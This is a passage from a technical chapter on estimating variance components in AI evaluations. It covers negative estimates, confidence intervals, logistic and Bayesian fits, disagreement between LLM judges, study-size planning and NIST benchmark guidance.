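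REML also assumes that, given the observed scores, whether a score is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. If people give up when they see a bad reply, the remaining scores will be too high and probably too similar. An evaluator should record such attempts as failures or low scores instead of leaving them blank.

### Negative estimates

A variance cannot be negative, but subtracting one mean square from another can give a negative estimate. In a gauge study in Purdue University's notes, three operators each measured 20 parts twice. The mean square was 0.71 for the interaction and 0.99 for the error, so the estimated interaction component is (0.71 − 0.99)/2 = −0.14. The true interaction is probably close to zero, and chance made its mean square smaller than the error mean square.

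Gauge software such as Minitab reports a negative variance component as zero (*Methods and formulas for gage R&R table in Crossed Gage R&R Study*). *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* follows a standard textbook in doing the same before calculating its coefficients. This is sensible for a single table, but across many studies it makes small components look larger on average, because it raises the estimates that fall below zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Reporting the original estimate as well lets other researchers combine results without this bias.

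Mean squares and REML no longer give the same estimates when a mean-squares estimate is negative. Replacing the interaction estimate of −0.14 with zero leaves the Purdue error variance at 0.99. REML in its usual form does not allow negative values, so it sets the interaction to zero and re-estimates everything else. This amounts to pooling the interaction with the error and gives an error variance of 0.88. The operator component also falls, from 0.015 to 0.011. Both values are tiny compared with the variance between parts, about 10, so the choice of method makes no practical difference here.

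The limit at zero also affects significance tests. Programs that compare a model with and without one component usually treat the estimate as if it could fall on either side of zero. A variance cannot be negative, and Stanford AIMS Lab explains that the test therefore needs a different reference distribution. In the simplest case, this halves the usual p-value. The chapter also recommends checking whether a component changes the conclusion, such as the ranking of the models, before deciding whether to keep it, since a statistically significant component can still make no difference to a decision.

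### Intervals, and studies with few operators

The uncertainty of a mean square depends on its degrees of freedom. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a mean square MS with ν degrees of freedom runs from

ν × MS / χ²₀.₉₇₅ to ν × MS / χ²₀.₀₂₅

where the denominators are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. For the eight operators, ν is 7 and the percentiles are 16.0 and 1.69. The interval therefore runs from 0.44 to 4.14 times the estimate, or from about 2,450 to 23,200. Subtracting the interaction mean square of 600 and dividing by 100 gives an operator variance between about 18 and 226.

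The next table gives approximate intervals for all five components, which allow for chance variation in both mean squares used to calculate each estimate. A 2005 book by Burdick, Borror and Montgomery covers such intervals for gauge studies in detail.

| Component | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 180 | 81 to 617 |
| Operator | 50 | 18 to 226 |
| Operator × task | 30 | 10 to 59 |
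| Prompt | 40 | 25 to 64 |
| Run | 100 | 90 to 112 |

The study estimates run variance much more precisely than operator variance, even though both estimates come from the same 800 scores. The operator variance could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 226, so the study can't show whether it is larger or smaller than the run variance of 100.

With three operators, the interval is much wider. The operator mean square has only two degrees of freedom, so the interval runs from 0.27 to 39.5 times the estimate, as mentioned earlier. If the mean square were again 5,600, the standard deviation between operators could be anything from about 3 to 47 points. Scores between 0 and 100 cannot have a standard deviation above 50, so the study would have ruled out almost none of the larger possible values.

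Large AI evaluations have the same weakness. *Ask Which, Not How Good* collected 350,000 judgements, but its estimate of the variance between AI systems was based on at most a few dozen systems in each set. The uncertainty in that estimate was more than 100% of its value.

A common alternative to the formula is the *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples from the data with replacement, recalculates the components for each and reports the range of the results. It does not require a normal distribution, but the analyst has to resample whole groups, since drawing single scores would ignore the resemblance between scores from the same person. Żatuchin resampled whole combinations of model and prompt 2,000 times, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* resampled whole models 10,000 times. The bootstrap does not help with three operators, because one resample in nine would contain the same person three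 times and so show no variance between operators, and no resample could contain anyone more skilled than the best of the three or less skilled than the worst.

### Pass-or-fail scores

Many AI tasks have only two outcomes, such as a program passing or failing its tests. An analyst can code these as 1 and 0 and calculate the same mean squares. The components are then variances on the probability scale.

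The usual alternative is a *logistic mixed model*, which adds up the effects on the log-odds scale:

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + T + O + (TO) + Q

This formula has no term for the run, because a run's randomness comes from whether an attempt with probability p succeeds. To calculate shares of the variance, analysts need a run variance on the log-odds scale. They treat each run as having a hidden score, equal to its log-odds plus random noise, and the run passes if that score is above zero. This description matches the model if the noise follows a standard logistic distribution, which has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29.

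The figure π²/3 is the same for every data set, so it isn't an estimate of how random the model is. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, contrast it with 1/(p(1 − p)), which approximates the effect of pass-or-fail randomness on the original scale. This alternative depends on the success rate, p, and is never below 4, so using the smaller π²/3 makes every other source of variance look somewhat larger. In the paper's simulated data on beetle colours, differences between populations made up 22.6% of the variance with π²/3 and 19.5% with the alternative.

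The choice of scale can also create or remove an interaction. Suppose two operators always differ by 1 in log-odds of success, and their average log-odds is 0 on one task and 2.94 on another. On the harder task, they succeed 38% and 62% of the time, a gap of 24 points. On the easier one, they succeed 92% and 97% of the time, a gap of 5 points. In the table, these two tasks and two operators are the whole population.

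| Source | Share on the log-odds scale | Share on the probability scale |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 38.0% | 24.6% |
| Operator | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| Operator × task | 0% | 1.2% |
| Run | 57.6% | 71.5% |

Both columns correctly describe the same four success rates. Real data show similar differences. In Messing's MMLU analysis, the prompt terms' share was 2.7% with an ordinary linear model and 6.1% with a logistic one. Hardy and colleagues found a much larger gap on SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks on which every AI model scored under 10%. Tasks accounted for 24% of the variance with a linear model and 77% with a logistic one, while the task-model interaction fell from 13% to 1%. Near the bottom of the scale, even large differences in log-odds amount to only a few percentage points.

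Hardy and colleagues conclude that linear models underestimate the share of the variance due to named sources such as tasks and models. That is true if the evaluator is measuring an underlying ability on the log-odds scale. I think an evaluator who wants to know how often users will get different results should prefer the probability scale, because users experience passes and failures. The log-odds scale is better for comparing operators across tasks that differ greatly in difficulty, because any operator's advantage in percentage points shrinks on easy tasks.

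Shares from the two scales should not be compared with each other. A log-odds share also gives the wrong answer in a formula meant for percentages. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, a paper on medical trials, warns against using a share based on π²/3 directly to calculate a sample size. To convert the results, an analyst can use the fitted model to simulate many tasks, operators and prompts, turn each log-odds into a probability, and calculate the variances of those probabilities.

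NIST used models of this kind to analyse results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. When the statistical model's assumptions fitted the data, its estimates of general accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. An evaluator should therefore check those assumptions before relying on the narrower intervals. Nakagawa and colleagues also recommend fitting such models with more than one program, because different programs sometimes give different answers.

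### When Bayesian fitting helps

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values of each component are plausible before the study. It combines the prior with the data to produce a *posterior*, a joint distribution for all the components. The analyst can then draw thousands of sets of components from the posterior and calculate a share or a gauge percentage for each set, which gives an interval for that share or percentage.

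A Bayesian fit is most useful when a factor has few levels, many combinations are missing, or nearly every attempt passes or fails. An ordinary fit may then set a component to exactly zero, which looks like evidence that the source has no effect. Hardy and colleagues had 33 tasks and two scaffolds for AssistantBench, a test of web research. An ordinary logistic fit put both the model share and the scaffold share at 0%. The Bayesian fit put them at 2.4% and 18.1% on average, with a wide range of possible values.

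The prior can also dominate the result. The table shows four estimates of the share of variance due to the scaffold on GAIA, a test of general assistants. All four use the same data, which covers two scaffolds.

| Type of model | Ordinary fit | Bayesian fit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.1% | 47.1% |
| Logistic | 2.9% | 19.4% |

The prior probably accounts for much of the 47.1%. Hardy and colleagues used the same default prior for both Bayesian fits, and it implies standard deviations of around 2. That is reasonable for log-odds, but a score between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, and about 85% of the prior lies above that limit. Two scaffolds provided too little data to correct for this. They advise comparing several methods and, if the methods give different answers about which sources matter most, concluding that the benchmark can't be used to settle the question.

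An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing a prior in the units of the score. For the 0–100 scores in the worked example, the prior might allow any standard deviation between operators from 0 upwards but give values above 20 points only a 5% chance. With three operators, that would make the 47-point upper limit very unlikely. The improvement would come from the evaluator's judgement, not the data, so the evaluator should state the prior and show the result under a different one. With 800 balanced scores, the prior would hardly affect the run component, and REML would be enough.

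For pass-or-fail tests with very few runs, *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proposes a method that works directly on the probability scale. It uses a mixture of beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1, to describe how success rates vary across questions. Treating prompt templates as questions gives an estimate of how much performance varies between templates. On real benchmark data, the method was more accurate than the alternatives the paper tested. It would suit a pilot study that can run each prompt only a few times.

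## Checking whether the scoring method creates the differences

In the worked example, one scorer marked each output once, so the five components include any scoring mistakes. The scorer is often another language model, known as a judge. Its scores can vary from run to run and depend on how its instructions are phrased. An evaluator can measure these effects by keeping the outputs and scoring them again in different ways.

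### How scoring errors enter the other components

Random scoring errors inflate the run component. If each output gets a single score,

observed run variance = σ²_model + σ²_scoring

The run component in the worked example was 100. Suppose the judge scores every saved output a second time, and the variance between the two scores for the same output averages 30. Then 70 of the 100 comes from the model and 30 from the judge. A model that always succeeds has no run variance, but a scorer that wrongly marks 5% of the model's outputs as failures at random creates an apparent variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.

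Consistent scoring errors affect other variance components, such as those for prompt wording and operator skill. Rigid answer matching, for example, makes a wording look harmful if that wording leads the model to put correct answers in an unexpected format. A judge that gives long replies higher scores can create an operator effect. Suppose long replies get 6 extra points, and half of the operators write prompts that produce long replies. If the two groups are otherwise equally skilled, the bonus puts one group 3 points above the average and the other 3 below, which adds 9 to the operator variance.

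A scorer can also hide real differences. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge gave credit for 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked and missed only 0.1% of those it contained. Weak answers lack more points, so they gain more from this leniency. If the error rates are the same for every answer, an answer with three points scores 3.7 on average and an answer with nine scores 9.1. The gap between them shrinks from 6 points to 5.4, and the variance between answers falls by about 20%.

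### Scoring the saved outputs again

To separate scoring from everything else, an evaluator gives the same saved outputs to several scorers, using several phrasings of the scoring instruction, and repeats each combination at least once. The model for a score is then

Y = μ + U + S + F + (US) + (UF) + (SF) + E

where U is the output, S the scorer, F the phrasing of the scoring instruction, and E the variation when the same scorer marks the same output again with the same instruction. E also absorbs the three-way interaction unless the analyst adds a term for it.

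The scorer effect S measures how generous each scorer is overall. It doesn't affect a comparison between operators if the same scorers mark everyone's outputs. The interaction (US) can affect the comparison, because it includes any tendency of a scorer to favour one operator's outputs. To check for this, the analyst splits U into task, operator, prompt and run as before, and adds an interaction between operator and scorer. If one scorer gives Anna 80 and Ben 70 on average, and another gives both 72, the gap between Anna and Ben depends on the scorer. The same check works for prompt wordings, with an interaction between wording and scorer.

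Repeating the same scoring instruction doesn't show how much the scores depend on its wording. In a pilot, Zhu's judge scored 20 answers twice and gave identical scores, so a reliability coefficient based on repeats would have been 1 even if the judge was inaccurate. Zhu therefore proposes scoring each of 210 answers with three paraphrases of the instruction, while keeping the answers and checklists fixed. Zhu has simulated this design but not yet tried it on a real judge. In one simulation, the judge always gave an answer the same score for a given phrasing, and the true variance due to phrasing was 0.175. Repeating one phrasing would have shown no variance, while the proposed design gave an average estimate of 0.177.

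Three phrasings are too few for a single study. Across simulated studies, the variance estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183, as large as the variance itself. Using ten phrasings would roughly halve that standard deviation.

This test can't detect an error that every scorer makes, so the evaluator also needs known answers or human ratings for some outputs. Outputs judges disagree about are a good place to start. Messing compared 45 scoring set-ups with the majority view of nine people on 50 responses about political institutions. The set-ups were less accurate on responses where their verdicts varied more, with a correlation of −0.68 between variance and accuracy. People should also rate some randomly chosen outputs, because judges may agree on a wrong score.

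### How much judges disagree

In a large crossed study of the scorer factor, *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian school essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay and essay question | 14,552 | 60.2% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge × essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Judge × essay question | 245 | 1.0% |
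| Repeated scoring | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe averaged 189 below them. The judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so an evaluator who looked only at correlations would have missed most of this difference. Switching the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points on the same essays. If a study made that switch partway through, and the old version scored one operator's outputs while the new version scored another's, the drop would look like a large difference in skill.

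Sunkavalli also paraphrased the scoring instructions. In Portuguese, the order of the judges from lenient to severe barely changed, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.89. On a set of English essays, the correlation was 0.56, so about 22% of pairs of judges swapped places. Testing one phrasing in one language would therefore not have shown how much the order depends on phrasing.

Messing found that the choice of judge model strongly affected ratings in a safety test. Three judge models rated whether 141 responses to hazardous requests were safe, using five phrasings of the scoring instruction, three temperatures and eight repeats, which produced 50,760 ratings. The interaction between judge and response accounted for 43.9% of the variance, while phrasing and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The judges mostly agreed on how many responses were safe but disagreed about which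 ones.

The phrasing figure applies to the judge's instructions, not to how users should word their requests. Messing also treats it as a lower bound because a language model wrote the alternative phrasings, which are probably more alike than those different researchers would write.

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) found a similar pattern with four judges, nine prompting strategies and 27 languages. The judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance, the strategy for 1.2% and their interaction for 5.6%. Translating the scoring instructions into the language of the text raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered the average Aya Expanse gave by 0.32 for the same texts.

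### Single scores and averages

As with wording, a judge's share of the variance depends on whether the variance is calculated for single scores or for an average. The 43.9% in Messing's safety test applies to single ratings. Averaging over the 141 items would shrink the interaction but not any differences in the judges' overall leniency, so those differences could become the larger source of variance in the final safety score.

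In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer each of the 80 conversation tasks in MT-Bench ten times, and five judges score every answer. Differences in the judges' average severity made up 18–29% of the variance in a single score, depending on the model being tested, but over 94% of the variance in a benchmark average based on one judge and one answer per task.

The proposed remedy is to rotate the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers. This cancels differences in average severity without requiring more scores. With five scores per task, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 51% of resamples when one randomly chosen judge scored everything, and in 20% when the judges rotated. In a study of operators, the evaluator should rotate the judges within each operator's outputs, since otherwise one operator might get more of the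 severe judges. Rotation does not remove a judge's preference for a particular style of answer.

### A language effect that depended on English

In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) analysed 12,933 answers about 20 brands, which three AI services gave when asked in eight languages. A program classified each answer as positive, neutral or negative. Neutral answers scored 0, while positive answers scored up to 1 and negative answers down to −1, depending on the program's confidence.

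In the first analysis, which included every language, query language was the largest systematic source of variation, accounting for 26.5% of the variance compared with 1.5% for the brand. The paper advised companies that track their reputation in AI answers to add languages before adding repeats.

Żatuchin also repeated the analysis without English, and the language share fell to 5.1%. The next table converts the published percentages into approximate variances, multiplied by 1,000 to make them easier to read.

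| Source | All eight languages | Without English |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 11.0 (26.5%) | 0.7 (5.1%) |
| Brand | 0.61 (1.5%) | 0.32 (2.2%) |
| Everything else | 29.9 (72.0%) | 13.4 (92.7%) |
| Total | 41.5 | 14.5 |

The brand's share of the variance rose even though its variance nearly halved, because the total variance fell by a larger proportion. Someone who saw only the shares might conclude that brands differ more when English is left out. Reporting the variances as well prevents this mistake.

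English alone is enough to produce the original result. The program marked 591 of the 1,620 English answers as negative (36%), compared with 77 of the 11,313 answers in other languages (0.7%). If seven languages averaged 0 and the eighth averaged −0.30, the variance between the eight averages would be 0.011, which matches the estimate for all eight languages. The first analysis therefore found a difference between English and the other seven languages, which is poor evidence of how much languages vary in general.

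English answers may be more critical, but the scoring program could also have created the difference. Its makers trained it on the sentiment of tweets, and English is the only one of the eight languages that appears in its documented sentiment training data. It may therefore miss criticism in the other languages that it would recognise in English. It also scores the tone of the whole text rather than the tone towards a particular brand, so criticism of a competitor could count against the brand in question. Żatuchin concludes that the data do not establish that English answers are more negative towards the brands.

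Scoring the saved answers again could help show whether the scoring program creates the difference between languages. Bilingual raters could judge a sample in each language without seeing the program's scores. The evaluator could also translate the non-English answers into English and run the program on the translations. If many scores then changed to negative, the program would be a likely cause of the difference, although the translation might also have changed the answers' tone.

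The scoring method may also explain the differences in *The Language Blind Spot* (2026), which used a multilingual sentiment classifier on AI answers about brands in 12 European languages. English and German answers had the most critical scores, and Estonian and Lithuanian answers the most positive. The paper suggests that the larger English and German media publish more critical journalism for the AI systems to draw on, but acknowledges that it has no media coverage data to confirm this. A classifier that recognises criticism better in English and German would produce a similar ranking.

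### Dropping one level at a time

Żatuchin's check works for any factor. The analyst removes one language, person, wording or judge, recalculates the variance components, and puts it back before removing the next. Removing the most extreme level normally lowers the variance somewhat. With eight normally distributed effects, removing the one furthest from the mean lowers the estimated variance by roughly 40% on average, but removing English lowered the language variance by about 93%. By contrast, when Messing left out each of the three safety judges in turn, the interaction of judge and item stayed between 33% and 45% of the variance, so no single judge had created it.

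A large drop shows where an effect comes from, but the effect may still be real. In the translation part of Mehrabi and colleagues' study, language accounted for 32.5% of the variance in scores, and for 3.0% after they removed one data set. That data set supplied about three-quarters of the translations and was the only one made up of machine translations, which varied in quality, while the others contained human translations. The judges may therefore have been right to give lower scores in some languages. An analyst who finds such a drop should report both results and investigate the level responsible instead of deleting it as an outlier.

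### What a share depends on

Each source's share of the variance depends on the tasks, people, wordings and scorers in the study. In a smaller safety analysis, Messing found that the interaction of judge and item, which reflects how much judges disagree about particular items, made up 23.8% of the variance with the original three judges, 28.3% with three open-weight models and 60.6% with three leading commercial ones.

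The choice of answers to score matters just as much. Zhu simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. A standard reliability coefficient (KR-20, which measures how consistently the checklist points rank the answers) rose from 0.01 to 0.68. On the real answers, it was 0.522 with the judge's verdicts and 0.523 with the correct ones. The coefficient depended mostly on the set of answers, so an evaluator could not use it to tell a good judge from a bad one.

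The form of the score can also change how much of the variance each source accounts for. When Messing's judges rated how conservative a text was from 1 to 5, differences between texts on the same topic made up 72.4% of the variance. When they chose the more conservative of two texts, the corresponding share was 13.1%, and the share from the interaction of judge and item rose from 12.8% to 29.7%. Part of this change may come from showing the judges two texts at once.

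A factor's large share of the variance also does not show that changing it would improve the results. Judge severity was the second-largest source of variance in Sunkavalli's study, but correcting each judge's average error with 100 human-scored essays only lowered the typical error on other essays from 191 to 160 points. Most of the error came from disagreements about particular essays, which a fixed correction cannot remove.

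A small share of the variation can be equally misleading, because it describes only the levels tested. If all the wordings in a study leave out the same useful instruction, adding that instruction could still raise every score.

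## Choosing the size of the next study and reporting the result

Once the variance components are known, an evaluator can use a D-study, introduced with generalizability theory, to plan the next study before paying for it. For an average score, each component is divided by the number of its levels that the average covers. In the worked example, let n_T be the number of tasks, n_O the number of operators, n_Q the number of prompts each operator writes per task, and n_R the number of runs of each prompt. The variance of the overall average is

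Var(Ȳ) = σ²_T/n_T + σ²_O/n_O + σ²_TO/(n_T n_O) + σ²_Q/(n_T n_O n_Q) + σ²_R/(n_T n_O n_Q n_R)

The square root of the average's variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far the average would fall from its true value in a typical repeat of the study.

The components in the worked example were 180 for tasks, 50 for operators, 30 for their interaction, 40 for prompts and 100 for runs. With ten tasks, eight operators, one prompt and one run, the variance is

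18 + 6.25 + 0.375 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 26.4

and the standard error is 5.1 points. Running every prompt ten times cuts the last term to 0.125, but the standard error falls only to 5.0, although the evaluator now pays for 800 outputs instead of 80. Doubling the tasks to 20 requires 160 outputs and lowers it to 4.0. Runs account for a quarter of the variance in a single score, but the average already covers 80 of them and only ten tasks.

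The original study, with two prompts per task and five runs of each, also has a standard error of 5.0. It needed the repeats to separate the components, but a follow-up that only estimates the average does not need them.

The formula also gives the lowest standard error that can be reached by expanding only one part of the study. With eight operators, the standard error cannot fall below √6.25 = 2.5, however many tasks are added.

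### The target population

These figures assume that the result should apply to new tasks and new people. If an organisation will use the model only for these ten tasks, the tasks are fixed and the first term disappears. The standard error is then 2.9, and doubling the number of operators to 16 lowers it to 2.0. The interaction term stays, because new people would have different strengths on the same ten tasks.

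The table gives the standard error for four targets. A dash means that the change would alter the target itself.

| The result should apply to | 10 tasks, 8 operators, 1 run | Ten runs | 20 tasks | 16 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, new people | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| These tasks, new people | 2.9 | 2.7 | – | 2.0 |
| New tasks, these people | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.2 | – |
| These tasks, these people | 1.3 | 0.8 | – | – |

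Extra runs make a large difference only in the last row, so an evaluator has to identify which row applies before deciding how many runs a study needs.

Wang gives a driving theory test with published questions as a case where only the listed questions matter. Most benchmarks are meant to measure a wider ability. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), calls the first target *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. The simplest error bar is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, this is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation in difficulty between questions, and a benchmark's questions are fixed.

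Generalized accuracy also depends on what the wider population of questions contains. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found that chemistry was particularly difficult for the 22 models tested. A model's accuracy on "questions like these" would therefore fall if the wider population contained more chemistry. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models, so an evaluator can't rely on such labels to pick a balanced set of tasks.

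The best design also depends on the study's purpose. If the evaluator wants to tell the eight operators apart instead of estimating their average, each operator's score on ten tasks has an error variance of (30 + 40 + 100)/10 = 17, and the generalizability coefficient is 50/(50 + 17) = 0.75. Running each prompt ten times raises the coefficient to 0.86, about as much as doubling the number of tasks. Extra runs barely improve the estimate of the average, but they help here because all operators attempt the same tasks, so task difficulty no longer counts as error.

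### Planning from a pilot

Messing recommends a small pilot that includes the factors expected to vary in real use. In one application, a pilot led to the same broad advice as a full run eight times larger. In simulations under the standard assumptions, the projection always identified the single change that would help most.

The standard error is harder to predict because the operator variance is so uncertain. Its 95% interval in the worked example ran from 18 to 226. For the study with 16 operators and fixed tasks, those limits give a standard error between 1.5 and 3.9, compared with the projected 2.0. An evaluator who must reach a certain precision should plan for a standard error closer to 3.9, or recruit operators in stages and recalculate after each stage.

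Żatuchin gives a rule for choosing the number of runs from a pilot:

n = 4 × residual variance / cell variance

A cell is one combination of prompt and model, and the residual is the variation between runs within a cell. The factor of 4 comes from aiming for a generalizability coefficient of 0.8, which requires the error variance of each cell's average to be a quarter of the variance between cells. For the five versions of one gift question mentioned earlier, the coefficient of 0.27 at five runs means that about 54 runs per cell are needed. The pilot is too small to settle on that number, because the coefficient's interval runs from zero, where no number of runs would be enough, to 0.52, where 19 would be.

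An earlier version of the protocol recommended fixed numbers of runs. Żatuchin withdrew those numbers after finding that they were based on synthetic data that had replaced the real files in the analysis. The revised method correctly predicted reliability in 37 of 39 cells from three independent data sets. All the evidence concerns brand recommendations, and a company affiliated with Żatuchin sells a product that uses the protocol.

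Costs also affect the choice. If the tasks and people are fixed, the best number of runs per prompt is

n_R = √((cost of a prompt / cost of a run) × (σ²_R / σ²_Q))

If each prompt costs $2 of a person's time and each run costs $0.05, the components in the worked example give √(40 × 2.5) = 10 runs per prompt. If the evaluator already has plenty of saved prompts, using another one costs nothing extra, so it is better to run more prompts once each.

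Messing tested this kind of budgeting on 200 MMLU questions. The projected best design was to add questions until all 200 were in use and then add wordings. For the same number of calls, asking each question three times with one wording produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as that design did. Asking each question once with one wording worked well until the questions ran out, but then its error stopped falling. At the larger budgets, the projected design had about half that error.

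Messing compared 360 designs for the safety test described earlier, where judges disagreed about particular responses. Using three judges and three phrasings of the scoring instruction, with one run of each combination, lowered the standard error by 49% and took nine times as many scorings as a single judge and phrasing. The full design, with five phrasings and eight repeats, took 120 times as many and lowered the error by only about 5% more.

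### Comparing two models

The paired comparison described earlier also works for people and wordings. When two models are tested with the same tasks, people and prompts, the shared effects cancel, leaving run noise and the interactions of tasks, people and prompts with the model. Suppose the components from the worked example split as follows for two similar models.

| Component | Total for one model | Shared by both models | Specific to each model |
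|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 180 | 160 | 20 |
| Operator | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Operator × task, and prompt | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Run | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With ten tasks, eight operators, one prompt and one run, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = 2 × (20/10 + 5/8 + 10/80 + 100/80) = 8

The factor of 2 is there because each model contributes its own interactions and run noise. The standard error is 2.8 points. Testing each model with different tasks and different people would give a variance of 2 × 26.4 = 52.8 and a standard error of 7.3 points. Using the same tasks but different people, as Bean and colleagues did in their medical trial, would give a standard error of 4.6 points.

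Extra runs are more useful in a paired comparison because pairing removes the large task component of the variance. Ten runs lower the standard error from 2.8 to 2.4, or from 2.0 to 1.3 if the tasks are fixed.

The calculation assumes both models receive identical prompts. If people write new prompts for the second model, the prompt effects no longer cancel completely, and people may do better because they remember the tasks. Replaying saved prompts avoids both problems, but it leaves out any gain from people adapting to the better model, which made up a large part of the improvement in the image study by Jahani and colleagues. An evaluator who wants to include that gain could have half the people start with each model and give them different tasks of similar difficulty the second time.

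Wang calculates how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when models score about 50%. The smallest difference that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect is about 12 points. Pairing the results by problem or averaging many answers to each problem lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Readers of published benchmarks often have only the two models' average scores. Wang found that, with one answer per question, the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. On 500 questions at 70% accuracy, the standard error of the difference is therefore about √(0.21/500) = 2.0 points, and a gap under about 4 points could easily be due to chance. This estimate covers only variation from questions and runs, and differences in wording, scaffold or people would increase the standard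 error.

### Total evaluation error

Messing calls the combined effect of all these sources *total evaluation error*, after a similar idea in survey research. In this framework, the evaluator fits a mixed model to pilot data, applies the projection formula and builds the confidence interval from the projected variance. The framework doesn't include the people who use the AI model, but an evaluator could add them as another random factor.

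Ordinary confidence intervals can become less trustworthy as a study grows. Messing used 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Three judge models scored each match with five phrasings of the instruction. An ordinary 95% interval based on a single judge and phrasing contained the average for all 15 combinations about as often as it should with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

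An invented example shows why. Suppose the true rate at which one model wins is 40%, and each combination of judge and phrasing has its own bias, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. With 100 matches, the ordinary standard error is 4.9 points, so the bias hardly matters and about 94% of intervals contain the true rate. With 2,000 matches, the standard error is 1.1 points and 77% of intervals contain the true rate. With 20,000 matches, 36% do. More matches narrow the interval around the average for one judge and one phrasing, but they don't move that average towards the true rate.

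Messing's wider intervals contained the "true" value, the average over the same three judges and five phrasings, at least 95% of the time. They were often too wide for estimating that average because they also allow for new judges and phrasings. In other simulations with a fixed panel of judges, they contained the true value 99–100% of the time. An evaluator who will always use the same panel should hold it fixed and resample only the matches.

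The method also assumes that repeated runs and wordings are interchangeable, that two-way interactions are enough, and that the random effects are independent and average zero. Messing simulated several violations of these assumptions and found a bias of at most 9%, but the simulations can't cover every possible problem. For example, the statistical model leaves out any interaction between the tested model and the judge, so it can't account for a judge that favours one developer's style.

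The reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, described in the section on wording, changes what the score is meant to estimate as well as the interval. The leaderboard's intervals included only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separated four of the 16 neighbouring pairs. Messing's intervals also allow for new tasks and new scaffolds, and they separated none of the pairs.

The scaffold term alone has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the gap between two equally good models would vary across scaffolds with a standard deviation of 3.5 × √2 = 4.9 points. A developer who has already chosen a scaffold can ignore that variation and look at the results for that scaffold. For everyone else, small differences on the leaderboard are weak evidence of which model is better.

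Overlap between confidence intervals is still a crude test of whether two models differ. Two independent intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores reaches 2.8 times its standard error, well above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The intervals can therefore overlap even when the scores differ significantly, and this is more likely if both models were tested on the same tasks. A confidence interval for the gap is a better basis for ranking the models.

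Variation between configurations also gives developers a way to inflate scores. Messing cites research showing that 27 private variants of Llama 4 were tested on Chatbot Arena before launch and only the best score was published. The best of 27 equally good entries will score about two standard deviations above their average by luck. With about 3,500 matches per model, Messing projects that this selection adds 10 points on the site's Elo rating scale under human voting, 41 with one judge and one phrasing, and 7 when averaging over three judges and five phrasings. Averaging reduces the gain from trying many variants, and disclosing the number of attempts lets readers allow for the remaining inflation.

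### The state of NIST's guidance

AI 800-3, published in February 2026, covers statistical analysis. Its companion, AI 800-2, covers the whole process of running an automated benchmark, from setting objectives to reporting results. NIST released a first draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In early December 2026, NIST's list of publications and news from the responsible centre included no final version. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI institutes, already refers readers to the draft for advice on evaluating agents.

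The draft is voluntary and covers only part of the problem. According to a comment by researchers at Princeton University, the draft names two sources of variation, the random sampling of outputs (the run component) and the choice of test items (the task component). It warns that an analysis may not account for prompt format, but it doesn't treat wording as a component to estimate. Because it concerns automated benchmarks, it doesn't cover operators either.

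The Princeton researchers, speaking for themselves and not the university, asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to recommend reporting how much each task's result varies between runs. The draft presents the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The projections above support the draft's approach for estimating an average, but the researchers' approach for judging whether an agent is dependable, because one run per task can't show how often the agent would fail on a second attempt.

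Later guidance may cover people more fully. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another draft, SP 2400-801, for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence. Uplift usually means how much access to an AI system improves what people can do, so measuring it directly requires human participants.

### What to report

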